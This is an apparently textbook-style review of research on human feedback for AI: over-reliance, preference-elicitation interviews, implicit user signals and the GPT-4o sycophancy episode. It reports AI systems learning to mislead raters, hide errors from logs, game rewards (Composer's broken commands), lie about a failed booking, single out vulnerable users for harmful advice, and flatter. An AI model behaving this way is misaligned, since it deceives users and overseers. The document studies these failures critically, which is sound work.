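The fourth row is only 1.6 points above the AI alone because people judged just 15% of the sentences, though they did about 11 points better than the AI on those. The team chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences as the test, which probably makes the combined figures slightly too high. The method also depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, as it was here. If the AI were confident in its wrong answers, those answers would not be passed to people to check.

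### Over-reliance

An assistant that is right 60% of the time might still help a person who is right more often, if the person uses its work selectively. The danger is over-reliance, where people follow the assistant into mistakes they wouldn't have made alone. Under-reliance means rejecting the assistant when it's right.

Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, testing about 72 people in each condition. The table shows how often people were right on the uncertain sentences in some of these conditions.

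| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| All that, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| All that, plus confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |
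| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the quoted evidence helped people when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. The verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but losses when it was wrong can easily cancel that gain. For example, if people do 15 points better on the 60% of sentences where the AI is right, they gain 9 points on average, but they lose those 9 points if they do 22.5 points worse on the other 40%. None of the forms that included the AI's reasoning or verdict significantly improved overall accuracy.

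The AI's verdict would mislead people much less often on the sentences where it is confident, but the AI also does well on those sentences without human help. Sending people only the hard cases gives them something useful to do, but any AI verdict they see is then unusually likely to be wrong.

The two opposing arguments were meant as a simple form of debate. They may have failed because they were twice as long as the next longest form of help, so people may have ignored them. The AI also had not been trained to argue both sides.

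Repeated warnings that the display's contents might be misleading did not stop people from over-relying on the verdicts. Jain and colleagues point to earlier research in which over-reliance often reflected a sensible trade-off, since checking an answer takes more effort than accepting it. Confidence figures and explanations have not reliably solved the problem, but asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance.

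Raters may also improve with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, individual unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate. This casts doubt on how much of the 91.3% came from the evidence. The unassisted raters in that comparison were from the first round, while the assisted group was open to anyone who had taken part since. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed. Practised raters later reached 90.3% without the evidence and with fewer votes per sentence. A developer who runs a long project with the same raters might therefore do better to train them than to build them an assistant.

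All of this evidence concerns questions of fact, as did most of Skywork's test of rater tools. Jain and colleagues needed to know which verdicts were wrong to detect over-reliance. If an assistant tells a rater that the warm reply is better for a nervous speaker and the rater agrees, researchers have no reference label for checking whether a good reason persuaded the rater or the rater just gave in.

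### Work that people can't check

Unlike in the cases discussed so far, the model being judged in training changes in response to people's judgements, so training can reward whatever they consistently miss. The 2017 robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object was an early example.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly raised the share that were correct. People also accepted more of the wrong outputs. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. They spent at least as long on each judgement as they did for outputs from before the training, so they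 hadn't become lazier. When the team trained models on correctness instead, the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since cast serious doubt on these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Even without the bugs, the programming experiment was an odd test of RLHF, because its reward didn't come from a model of human judgements. A program earned full marks by passing the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues found that this reward matched people's verdicts fairly well, but it's unsurprising that such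 a reward produces programs that pass easy tests and fail hard ones. For now, the original study is poor evidence of how often ordinary training teaches models to mislead people.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses raters who see only part of what happened. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a log without errors could mean either that the installation succeeded or that it failed and the agent hid the failure. The rater has to guess which happened, and the analysis represents that guess as a probability.

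Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, a failure is worth 0, and half of all installations fail. The rater thinks that 20% of clean logs hide an error, so they value a clean log at 0.8 on average and a visible error at 0. By the rater's estimate, an agent that leaves its errors visible will average 0.4, while an agent that hides them all will average 0.8, although it installs the software no more often.

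Making the rater more suspicious doesn't solve this. If the rater assumes that half of all clean logs contain a hidden error, which is exactly right for the agent that hides everything, a clean log still scores 0.5 and a visible error scores 0. Hiding errors then earns 0.5 on average, while leaving them visible earns 0.25. The advantage disappears only if the rater assumes that every clean log contains a hidden error, and then real successes earn nothing either. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because every rater sees the same log.

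Showing raters more information does help, for example by keeping a record of errors that the agent can't edit. The white lines added in 2017 gave raters more information about the robot hand, and FARPLS gives them more about contact force. But in each case somebody first had to work out what the raters were missing, and a fuller record is only useful if raters have time to read it.

Researchers also need reliable answers of their own to test whether such help works. Jain and colleagues could use labels from better raters because the sentences were simple enough for those raters to check. They expect such labels to become harder to get as models improve, and suggest there may already be no good way to get them for some questions, such as those about moral reasoning.

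## Can a language model find out what people want by interviewing them?

A chatbot could ask the nervous speaker whether they want help with the talk or mainly want to calm down, instead of offering two replies to choose between. A one-sentence answer might settle what dozens of comparisons would leave unclear, because people can give reasons for their preferences and mention things that neither reply contained. But the interviewer chooses what to ask and how to word it, which may change what people say.

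### The transcript as a specification

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. A language model reads a short description of a task, asks a person a question, and uses the answer to decide what to ask next. When time runs out, the whole transcript goes into the prompt of a language model, which predicts how the same person would judge new cases. The method uses the transcript as the specification, without training a reward model or changing any model's parameters.

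Their example is a reader who likes articles about tennis. This reader may follow professional tournaments or may want a better serve, and a handful of labelled articles might not show which. A follow-up question can. Li and colleagues describe the aim as maximising

α × agreement − β × effort

where agreement is how closely the model's predictions match the person's own judgements, effort is a cost such as the time spent or the words typed, and α and β set how much each counts. The trade-off resembles Bıyık and colleagues' penalty for effort, but the system doesn't actually calculate it. The researchers fixed the effort at five minutes and compared how much agreement each method achieved. Their interviewer, GPT-4, simply had instructions to ask informative questions that were easy to answer.

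They tried three types of question.

| Type | Example for a news reader | Main attraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An invented case to judge | Would you read this article about fusion cooking? | Concrete, and may be something the person hadn't considered |
| Yes or no | Do you like articles about health? | Covers a whole topic and is easy to answer |
| Open-ended | What are your hobbies, and why do you enjoy them? | Can bring up anything, but takes more thought |

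In early experiments, the researchers also let people chat freely with the model. The model repeated itself or followed the person's latest remark and strayed from the task, so they restricted each interview to one type of question.

The main experiment had 388 participants. Each spent up to five minutes with one method and then judged a set of test cases. The model tried to predict those judgments.

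| Task | Test cases | Alternatives to an interview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommending articles | 16 articles | Labelling random articles, labelling varied articles, writing a paragraph about one's tastes |
| Moral judgement | 28 situations in which someone wants to steal a loaf of bread | Writing a paragraph |
| Email rules | 54 addresses that may or may not be valid | Writing a paragraph |

For each case, the model predicted the probability that the person would say yes. A prediction of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if the person said no. Methods also got credit for improving the predictions early in the five minutes.

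Open-ended questions did better than every alternative on articles and emails, and about as well as a written paragraph on the moral cases. People generally found the interviews less mentally demanding than writing, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no.

The email result is weaker than it sounds because only the invented examples did significantly better than a model that had asked nothing. The open-ended questions beat the paragraphs but didn't clearly add to what GPT-4 could already guess. The task was also about what people believed about email addresses, which is closer to testing their knowledge than to finding out what they want. With only 20 to 30 people per method in each task, a modest advantage for interviews in the moral cases could easily have gone unnoticed.

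### Showing people behaviour and asking why

GATE works best when people can describe what they want, which is difficult when they want something like "respectful" behaviour. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) therefore introduces Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), a system that shows people a machine's behaviour and asks them to explain their reactions.

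The running example is a small grid divided into four orchards, each belonging to a different software agent. Agents earn rewards for picking apples and nothing for collecting garbage. The user wants one agent to pick apples while being respectful to its neighbours.

The software first sorts more than 1,000 recordings of the agent into clusters and picks the most typical recording from each, so that a few recordings cover very different behaviour. For each of these, the user says whether the agent acted respectfully and explains why in one to three sentences. From these explanations, GPT-4 Turbo guesses which features matter to the user and suggests others. For example, it might list whether the agent stays in its own orchard as a feature that seems to matter, and suggest stealing apples and helping with the garbage as other features. The user can accept or reject each suggestion, and can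 go back and explain their judgments of the first recordings again. Finally, the system collects the user's judgments on the recordings where its predictions are least certain, until its uncertainty falls below a set threshold.

The result is a reward model written in words. A language model reads the user's explanations and a text version of new behaviour, then judges whether the behaviour is respectful. Its judgements could serve as rewards for training an agent, or as labels for training a faster reward model.

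Blair and colleagues tested IRDA with 21 people who defined respectful behaviour in a setting with apple trees and nine who made ethical decisions for self-driving cars. People's definitions varied widely in both studies, and IRDA captured each person's definition significantly more accurately than the baseline systems did. Thirty people are too few to show how common any particular definition is. But the 21 definitions of respect differed enough that a single reward model fitted to all of them would be wrong for many of the participants.

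The suggestions help when the recordings leave out something important. For example, if the agent never steals an apple in the recordings a user sees, the user may not think to forbid it. But like the measurements in FARPLS, the suggestions may also introduce criteria the user didn't start with.

### Training the interviewer

GATE and IRDA both prompt a general-purpose model. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues at Google instead trained a model specifically to ask questions about film preferences (*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, 2025).

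The training data came from complete written profiles of viewers' tastes. A large model ordered the facts in each profile from general to specific and wrote questions that would reveal them. The software then removed the answers one question at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile was empty. Each step produced a training example that paired a partial profile with the question that would recover the next missing piece. A smaller model trained on these examples learned to ask about genre and decade first, then directors and tone, and later details such as special effects.

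After up to ten questions, the researchers compared the model's reconstructed profile with the original. Training raised the score from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. But another language model played the user and looked up each answer in the original profile, which a language model had also written, based on a person's film ratings. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to recover a hidden document efficiently. A real person may make up an answer to be polite, unlike a simulated user that reports having no preference when the profile doesn't contain one.

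### Turning answers into rules

If a model keeps only the interview transcript, it has to interpret it again for every decision, and the person can't easily see what the model has concluded. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, condense the interview into a short numbered list of rules. Their system, CLIPR, first looks at sample requests for which several responses would be acceptable, such as "Get me something to drink with my sandwich". It identifies how the options differ, for instance in temperature and sweetness, and asks about the differences that the conversation hasn't settled. When it judges that it has enough information, it writes the rules.

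CLIPR then monitors how often the user accepts its decisions. If that rate drops unusually far below its past average, the system may ask another question and propose a new rule. It adopts the new rule only if it would have done at least as well as the old one on decisions the user has already judged. This protects good rules against a careless answer, but it could also make it harder for CLIPR to adapt when people change their minds, because their old judgements count against the new rule. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay stable while the system is in use.

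| Test | Who answered the questions | CLIPR | GATE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen requests | A language model | 83.3% | 64.0% |
| Tidying a house | A language model | 47.8% | 33.8% |
| Fetching objects | A language model | 67.1% | 60.3% |
| Kitchen requests like the samples | 30 people | 84.0% | 69.5% |
| Requests in new settings | 30 people | 87.3% | 85.3% |

The difference in the last row is not statistically significant. Hyk and Saisubramanian attribute CLIPR's lead to the explicit rules, but CLIPR also sees sample tasks before choosing its questions and can ask again after mistakes, so the rules may not explain the whole lead. In the human study, the researchers held the preference profile fixed for all the methods. This makes the comparison fairer, but the accuracy figures then mainly measure how well each system represents and applies the information it has received. Rules that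 one language model wrote often worked in another, which would be useful for anyone who switches assistants.

Of the 30 participants, 29 agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately. But condensing an interview into rules can change its meaning. In one published excerpt, a user answers "Cold, always" to CLIPR's question about whether they prefer cold or hot drinks with a meal. The resulting rule is to always serve drinks cold, with no mention of meals. The user also says to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, which becomes a rule against caffeine after lunch. A user who eats at noon and wants coffee at one would quickly notice this error and could fix it by changing a few words.

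### Letting people correct the inference

Comparisons don't offer that chance, because a reward model stores what it has learned as thousands of numbers. Comparisons also don't show why a person made a choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. We assume that the student likes small classes, but nothing in a standard preference model rules out a preference for names that come early in the alphabet.

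To narrow down the explanations, they had a language model give reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense the reasons into ten dimensions. For films, these included emotional depth, action and humour. The software located each dimension in the numerical representation of the options, so it could translate a learned preference into words and a correction back into numbers.

In the experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. One group only made choices. For the other two groups, the software displayed three inferences after every choice, for example that the person loves action films. One of these groups could keep or remove each inference, and the other could move it to a different level, from wanting to skip such films to loving them.

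Restricting the model to the ten dimensions made its predictions 8.1 percentage points more accurate on dilemmas and 6.8 on films than restricting it to ten random directions. But random directions are a weak baseline. A standard statistical method that picks the ten directions along which the options vary most did about as well as the ten dimensions on films, though not on dilemmas. The next table shows what people's edits added to the ten dimensions. In the last column, positive numbers mean that people preferred the summary that included their edits, rated on a six-point scale.

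| Task | What people could do | Change in accuracy | Preference for the edited summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas | Change the level | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films | Keep or remove | −0.7 points (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films | Change the level | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

The edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. But people's approval of a summary was a poor indicator of how accurate the predictions were. When people kept or removed inferences about films, they clearly preferred the resulting summary, but the predictions did not improve. The largest gain in accuracy came with the weakest approval. However, people judged summaries from the live version of the software, while the accuracy figures use settings the researchers tuned afterwards.

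People would naturally like a description that repeats what they have just said about themselves. That description may be the better one if, for example, they say they love serious films but choose comedies because they are tired. The developer can't tell from the mismatch whether to trust the statement or the choice.

### Interviews at scale

Companies can also use AI interviews to study what large numbers of people think. In December 2025, Anthropic introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a tool it used to have its Claude model interview 1,250 professionals about how they use AI at work. Human researchers then analysed the results. Such findings can influence what a company builds, but this route is much less direct than GATE's, where a model bases its predictions about each person on that person's transcript. Moral graph elicitation also uses a chatbot to interview people about their values,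 then asks participants which of the resulting values are wiser.

A human interviewer who asks leading questions will bias one set of interviews, but a widely used model that does the same could bias thousands of interviews in the same direction. Collecting more interviews with that model wouldn't average out the error.

### Does the interviewer change the answers?

Li and colleagues checked whether the interviews shifted people's preferences. For each test question, they compared the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph. The shares were similar, and they conclude that the interviews had no such effect.

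The check could easily miss a real shift in opinion. If an interview makes some people stricter about stealing bread and others more lenient, the overall share can stay the same. With 25 people in a group, a share near 50% also has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The main experiment can't reveal such a shift either, because people judged the test cases after their interviews. If the interviewer had talked someone into a new opinion, the model could predict that opinion from the transcript and score well.

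*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured people's values before and after a conversation. In this preregistered study, 200 US adults each worked through three real dilemmas from people seeking advice, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live. For each dilemma, participants wrote their advice and then completed part of a standard questionnaire about their own values, rating from 1 to 6 how much they resembled the people it described.

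Only the second round differed between groups. Three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots were prompted to act as thinking partners and not to recommend an action or advocate any values. The fourth group instead read a fixed AI-written list of considerations, so the study measures the effect of conversation beyond that of reading AI text.

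The researchers focused on the balance between personal values, such as independence and achievement, and social values, such as security, tradition and care for others. Compared with the reading group, people who chatted with ChatGPT moved towards personal values by 0.43 points, those who chatted with Claude by 0.38 and those who chatted with Gemini by 0.31. These changes are moderate, at 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for a group of values that includes achievement and power. Ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

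The shift didn't last. By the end of the third round, which involved no AI and took about six minutes, the differences from the reading group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none were significant. However, people who had talked to ChatGPT or Gemini had by then come to vary less than the reading group in how strongly they favoured some values over others, though they had not become more alike in which values they favoured.

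This is only indirect evidence about preference interviews, because the chatbots were helping people advise somebody else and every dilemma was between personal goals and obligations to others. A chatbot that asks about favourite films may have no such effect. The conversations also took 3.7 minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time to think may have caused some of the change.

A temporary shift can still matter a great deal for an elicitation tool, though. GATE and CLIPR both collect answers during the conversation, when any influence should be strongest. CLIPR then turns those answers into rules for later use, so a six-minute rise in someone's ambition could lead to a permanent instruction. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before the conversation, using a separate method as well, or asking again later.

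Asking people whether the chatbot seemed fair probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because participants rated all three chatbots favourably and their ratings didn't predict how far their values had moved. The chatbot's instructions may matter more. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot told to change people's moral judgements changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. A company that wanted particular answers could therefore shift people's values much more than the thinking partners did.

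### Helping people reflect or steering them

A system can also influence people when it tells them what it has concluded. For *AI and My Values* (2026), Yun, Su and Wang had 20 people in their twenties chat with a companion chatbot called Day for about a month. Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and had instructions to talk like a curious friend, with no mention of values. Afterwards, a language model used each person's chats to predict their answers to a 57-item values questionnaire, and the researchers showed the participants these predictions with explanations.

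On a six-point scale, the model's predictions exactly matched 30% of the answers people gave and came within one point of 64%. Two random answers would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time, so the model had learned something, but not enough to replace the questionnaire. When people compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers. Some of the model's reasoning was absurd, such as rating one man as caring little about wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab.

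Several people changed their minds after reading the explanations. One woman realised that she had misread some questions about leadership and that the model had interpreted them correctly. She could confirm this by rereading the questions, without trusting the model's assessment of her. Another woman had said she cared a lot about nature, but the model's rating was low. She accepted that she did little to protect it, and so distinguished caring from acting, which the questionnaire hadn't asked her to do.

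A third participant had rated the importance of his country's security and stability 5 out of 6. The model rated it 2, with the explanation that he didn't think about it. He replied, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." But the subject had never come up in his chats with Day, and the model had treated its absence as a sign that he didn't care. The fluent explanation was enough to make him doubt his own answer, which Yun and colleagues see as automation bias, a form of over-reliance.

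These cases differ in whether the person gained something they could check or use for themselves. The misread question and the distinction between caring and acting both meet that standard, but the remark about security gave the man no new information about his country or himself. Agreement with the machine is a much worse test, because all three people agreed to some extent, and the film experiment showed that people can prefer one summary over another even when it predicts their choices no better.

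Developers could also check whether the interviewer's suggestions steer users. In the orchard example, they could randomly choose which extra features to mention to each user. If users who hear about garbage nearly always add it to their definition of respect, while those who hear about noise add noise instead, the interviewer is supplying much of the definition. Steering would be less of a concern if most users rejected the suggestions or gave the same definition whichever ones they heard.

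This experiment can't settle every case, because a reminder may bring up something a person cares about but would otherwise have forgotten. Asking again a week later, with a different interviewer who also gives reasons against the addition, would help distinguish a considered view from a passing one. It is less clear what to conclude about someone who had no opinion until the question came up, since the interview may have created the preference.

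A developer can at least record where each idea came from. An interview transcript shows whether the user or the model first mentioned garbage, but a list of rules usually doesn't, so a user who reads the list a month later may mistake the model's suggestion for their own idea.

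## Can a tool learn from what users do instead of asking them?

Interviews take people's time and may influence their answers. A chatbot in daily use already collects reactions without asking for them. If the nervous speaker reads the blunt reply and types "That's not helping, I'm really scared", the developer can learn that the reply failed and why. The table lists the main signals that a product can record, each with a second explanation that a developer would miss by taking the signal at face value.

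| Signal | What the speaker might do | What else it could mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs or emoji | Put a heart on the warm reply | A polite goodbye |
| Choice between two replies | Pick the warm one when the product offers both | It was quicker to read |
| Rephrased request | Ask again and mention the fear | The speaker now wants something else |
| Edit | Delete half of a practice schedule | The speaker has less time than expected |
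| Accepted suggestion | Keep a suggested opening line | The speaker plans to rewrite it later |
| Continued use | Come back the next evening | The first evening's advice didn't work |

Users rarely click to give feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. Many researchers have therefore looked for feedback in what users type.

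### How much feedback do chats contain?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, started with 300 conversations of more than one reply from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 models. They removed offensive and non-English chats, which left 223. Of these, 77 contained explicit feedback, with 101 instances in total. Users repeated or rephrased their request 37 times, pointed out an error 31 times (18 of them with a correction), asked for clarification 24 times and praised the model only 9 times.

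Software has trouble finding these passages. A language model found 58 of the 101 that the human annotator had marked, along with 76 others that the annotator hadn't. Many of the about 115,000 chats it flagged as containing feedback in the full collection are therefore probably false alarms.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Users tried again with some feedback in 26.5% of messages and gave praise in only 1.25%. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83% of messages, though most people who got a good answer straight away had left by then.

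Praise can also be misleading. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that many of the LMSYS requests that led to praise were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, with users praising it to encourage harmful answers. *WildReward* (2026) describes users who complain when a model correctly refuses a request. A developer who rewards praised replies and penalises criticised ones would therefore be training the model to give in to requests it should refuse.

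### From a chat log to a training example

Jin and colleagues use what a user's complaint says, as well as the fact that the user complained. Suppose someone asks how to get into the habit of drawing every day, receives a vague answer and writes, "Could you provide more details?" GPT-4o labels this message as a retry with feedback. A Llama model then reads the request, the vague answer and the complaint, and writes a more detailed answer. The software stores the two answers as a pair and marks the new one as preferred. It adds a short profile of the user, drawn from past chats, because a request for detail may reflect one person's taste. A reward model scores both answers, and the software drops the pair if the new answer scores lower. A second filter removes other poor examples, and the rest go into DPO training.

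The user never saw the second answer, so the stored "preference" is a guess about what would have satisfied them, though it seems to be a useful one. An AI judge preferred the model's replies to ChatGPT's in 32.5% of cases before training and 52% after. A model trained on answers rewritten without the user's feedback reached 46.3%, so the feedback itself accounts for only about 6 of the 20 points gained. Without the filters, Jin and colleagues gained 2.5 points.

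The 2024 experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a similar weakness. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on replies that users had praised, beat the same model without that training in 78% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Training on randomly chosen replies instead gave 75%, so most of the improvement evidently came from learning how a chatbot talks.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without rewritten answers. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet, demands only yes or no, and gets "YES, water is wet." The user complains. The software now shows the model this complaint in advance and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its reply. The training signal for each word is

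ln(probability with the complaint / probability without it)

The words after "YES" become less likely, so training discourages them. If the user had changed the subject instead, the probabilities would barely have moved. After training on 14,000 real conversations, Qwen3-8B improved by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points on all five tests. A smaller Qwen model gained 8.2 points on one test but lost 1.2 on another, and two other models changed little. The method also assumes that the complaint is justified, so a user who objects to a sensible refusal would presumably push the model the wrong way.

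Such modest gains could mean that user feedback adds little, or that the tests don't measure what it adds. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue for the second explanation. They had a language model insert errors into good replies, for example by shortening a database command so that it deleted all user accounts instead of only the inactive ones. Other models then tried to improve the replies, with or without feedback.

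| | Errors fixed without feedback | Errors fixed with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors, small model | 43% | 78% |
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |

An AI judge that hadn't seen the feedback then compared the two versions. In real chats where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that version 54% of the time for the small model and 34% for the large one. These figures are uncertain because the automatic check for whether a reply had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human annotators on real chats. The check agreed well with them on the planted errors, but even there the judge preferred the large model's corrected version only 55% of the time. Jin and colleagues' pipeline also relies on a model's judgement to filter replies,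 so it may be throwing away some of the corrections that users most needed.

### Accepted and rejected code

Programming tools get a clearer signal, because people either use a suggestion or they don't. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how the code editor Cursor trains the model that predicts a programmer's next edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day. In their simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

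0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 25%. Cursor released a new version to users, collected their reactions and was ready for the next training step within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, people accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, assuming they gave the model as many chances to make them. The benefit was that it interrupted them less.

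Acceptance is still weak evidence that the code is good. GitHub's *The road to better completions* therefore reports how many accepted characters programmers kept, alongside the acceptance rate. Cursor uses a similar measure for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that training on user responses made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and users 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up.

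Composer also learned to avoid low rewards without doing better work. The training software discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers fixed both problems. They argue that a model can cheat a simulated test more easily than it can fool real users, and that a reward which captures what users want can only lead to a better model. The second claim is true by definition, but it doesn't settle whether any reward built from clicks and edits captures what users want.

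### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to please users at the expense of the truth or their own interests. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

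OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update it examines added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

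To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If the signals are weighted 0.9 and 0.1, the candid reply scores 0.22 higher overall, but if they are weighted 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply scores 0.02 higher. With a weak penalty for drifting, training can turn even that small advantage into a strong tendency to flatter. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights or describe an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so it's unclear how much of the sycophancy came from that signal.

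OpenAI's tests before the launch had looked good, but none of the tests it uses to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the model had been trained to get.

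On 29 April, OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Three days later, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

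### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had tried this kind of training with simulated users the year before, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked to users played by other language models, which rated its replies. The researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with new conversations.

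In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave the chatbot bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked to it as they might to a therapist, and it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when they wanted that encouragement.

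At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then reduced the share to 2% in the therapy setting and had the other users reward sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from their background descriptions and encourage only them, while treating the others properly. This earns more approval than treating all users the same way. The descriptions hinted that the 2% were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that hint.

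This also makes the problem hard to detect. Someone who reads 50 random conversations should expect to find only one with a vulnerable user. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved those scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried to talk people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

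Williams and colleagues wrote the vulnerability into the simulated users, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward harmful advice. It shows what training can do if such people exist and the chatbot can recognise them. For evidence from real people, they cited the study by Wen and colleagues, whose results are now in serious doubt.

Later evidence from live products shows milder behaviour. Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart, then used it alongside their usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. In tests on real users, hearts became 9.7% more frequent with a small weight on the new reward and 28% more frequent with a larger one. The chatbot's tone also became more "positive and bubbly". When the researchers optimised too hard for hearts, it began to end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!",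 which was effective because users often give hearts when they say goodbye. This study and the GPT-4o episode confirm that a model can learn to pursue approval for its own sake, but they don't show that a model will single out vulnerable people.

### Engagement and endorsement

Developers could try to avoid these problems by having a language model predict what people like. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared such predictions with votes on 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked each answer only against other answers to the same question, because popular questions attract more votes. They also asked language models to write answers aimed at four levels of popularity.

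To make an answer more popular, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Real answers with emotional appeal and memorable wording tended to get more votes, and those with explicit reasoning slightly fewer. The researchers trained a program on the AI-written answers to predict popularity from these qualities. Its rankings of other AI-written answers correlated at 0.95 with the intended order, where 1 is perfect. For real answers the correlation was −0.07, no better than guessing. Four language models asked to rank real answers directly did little better, with average correlations between −0.13 and 0.18.

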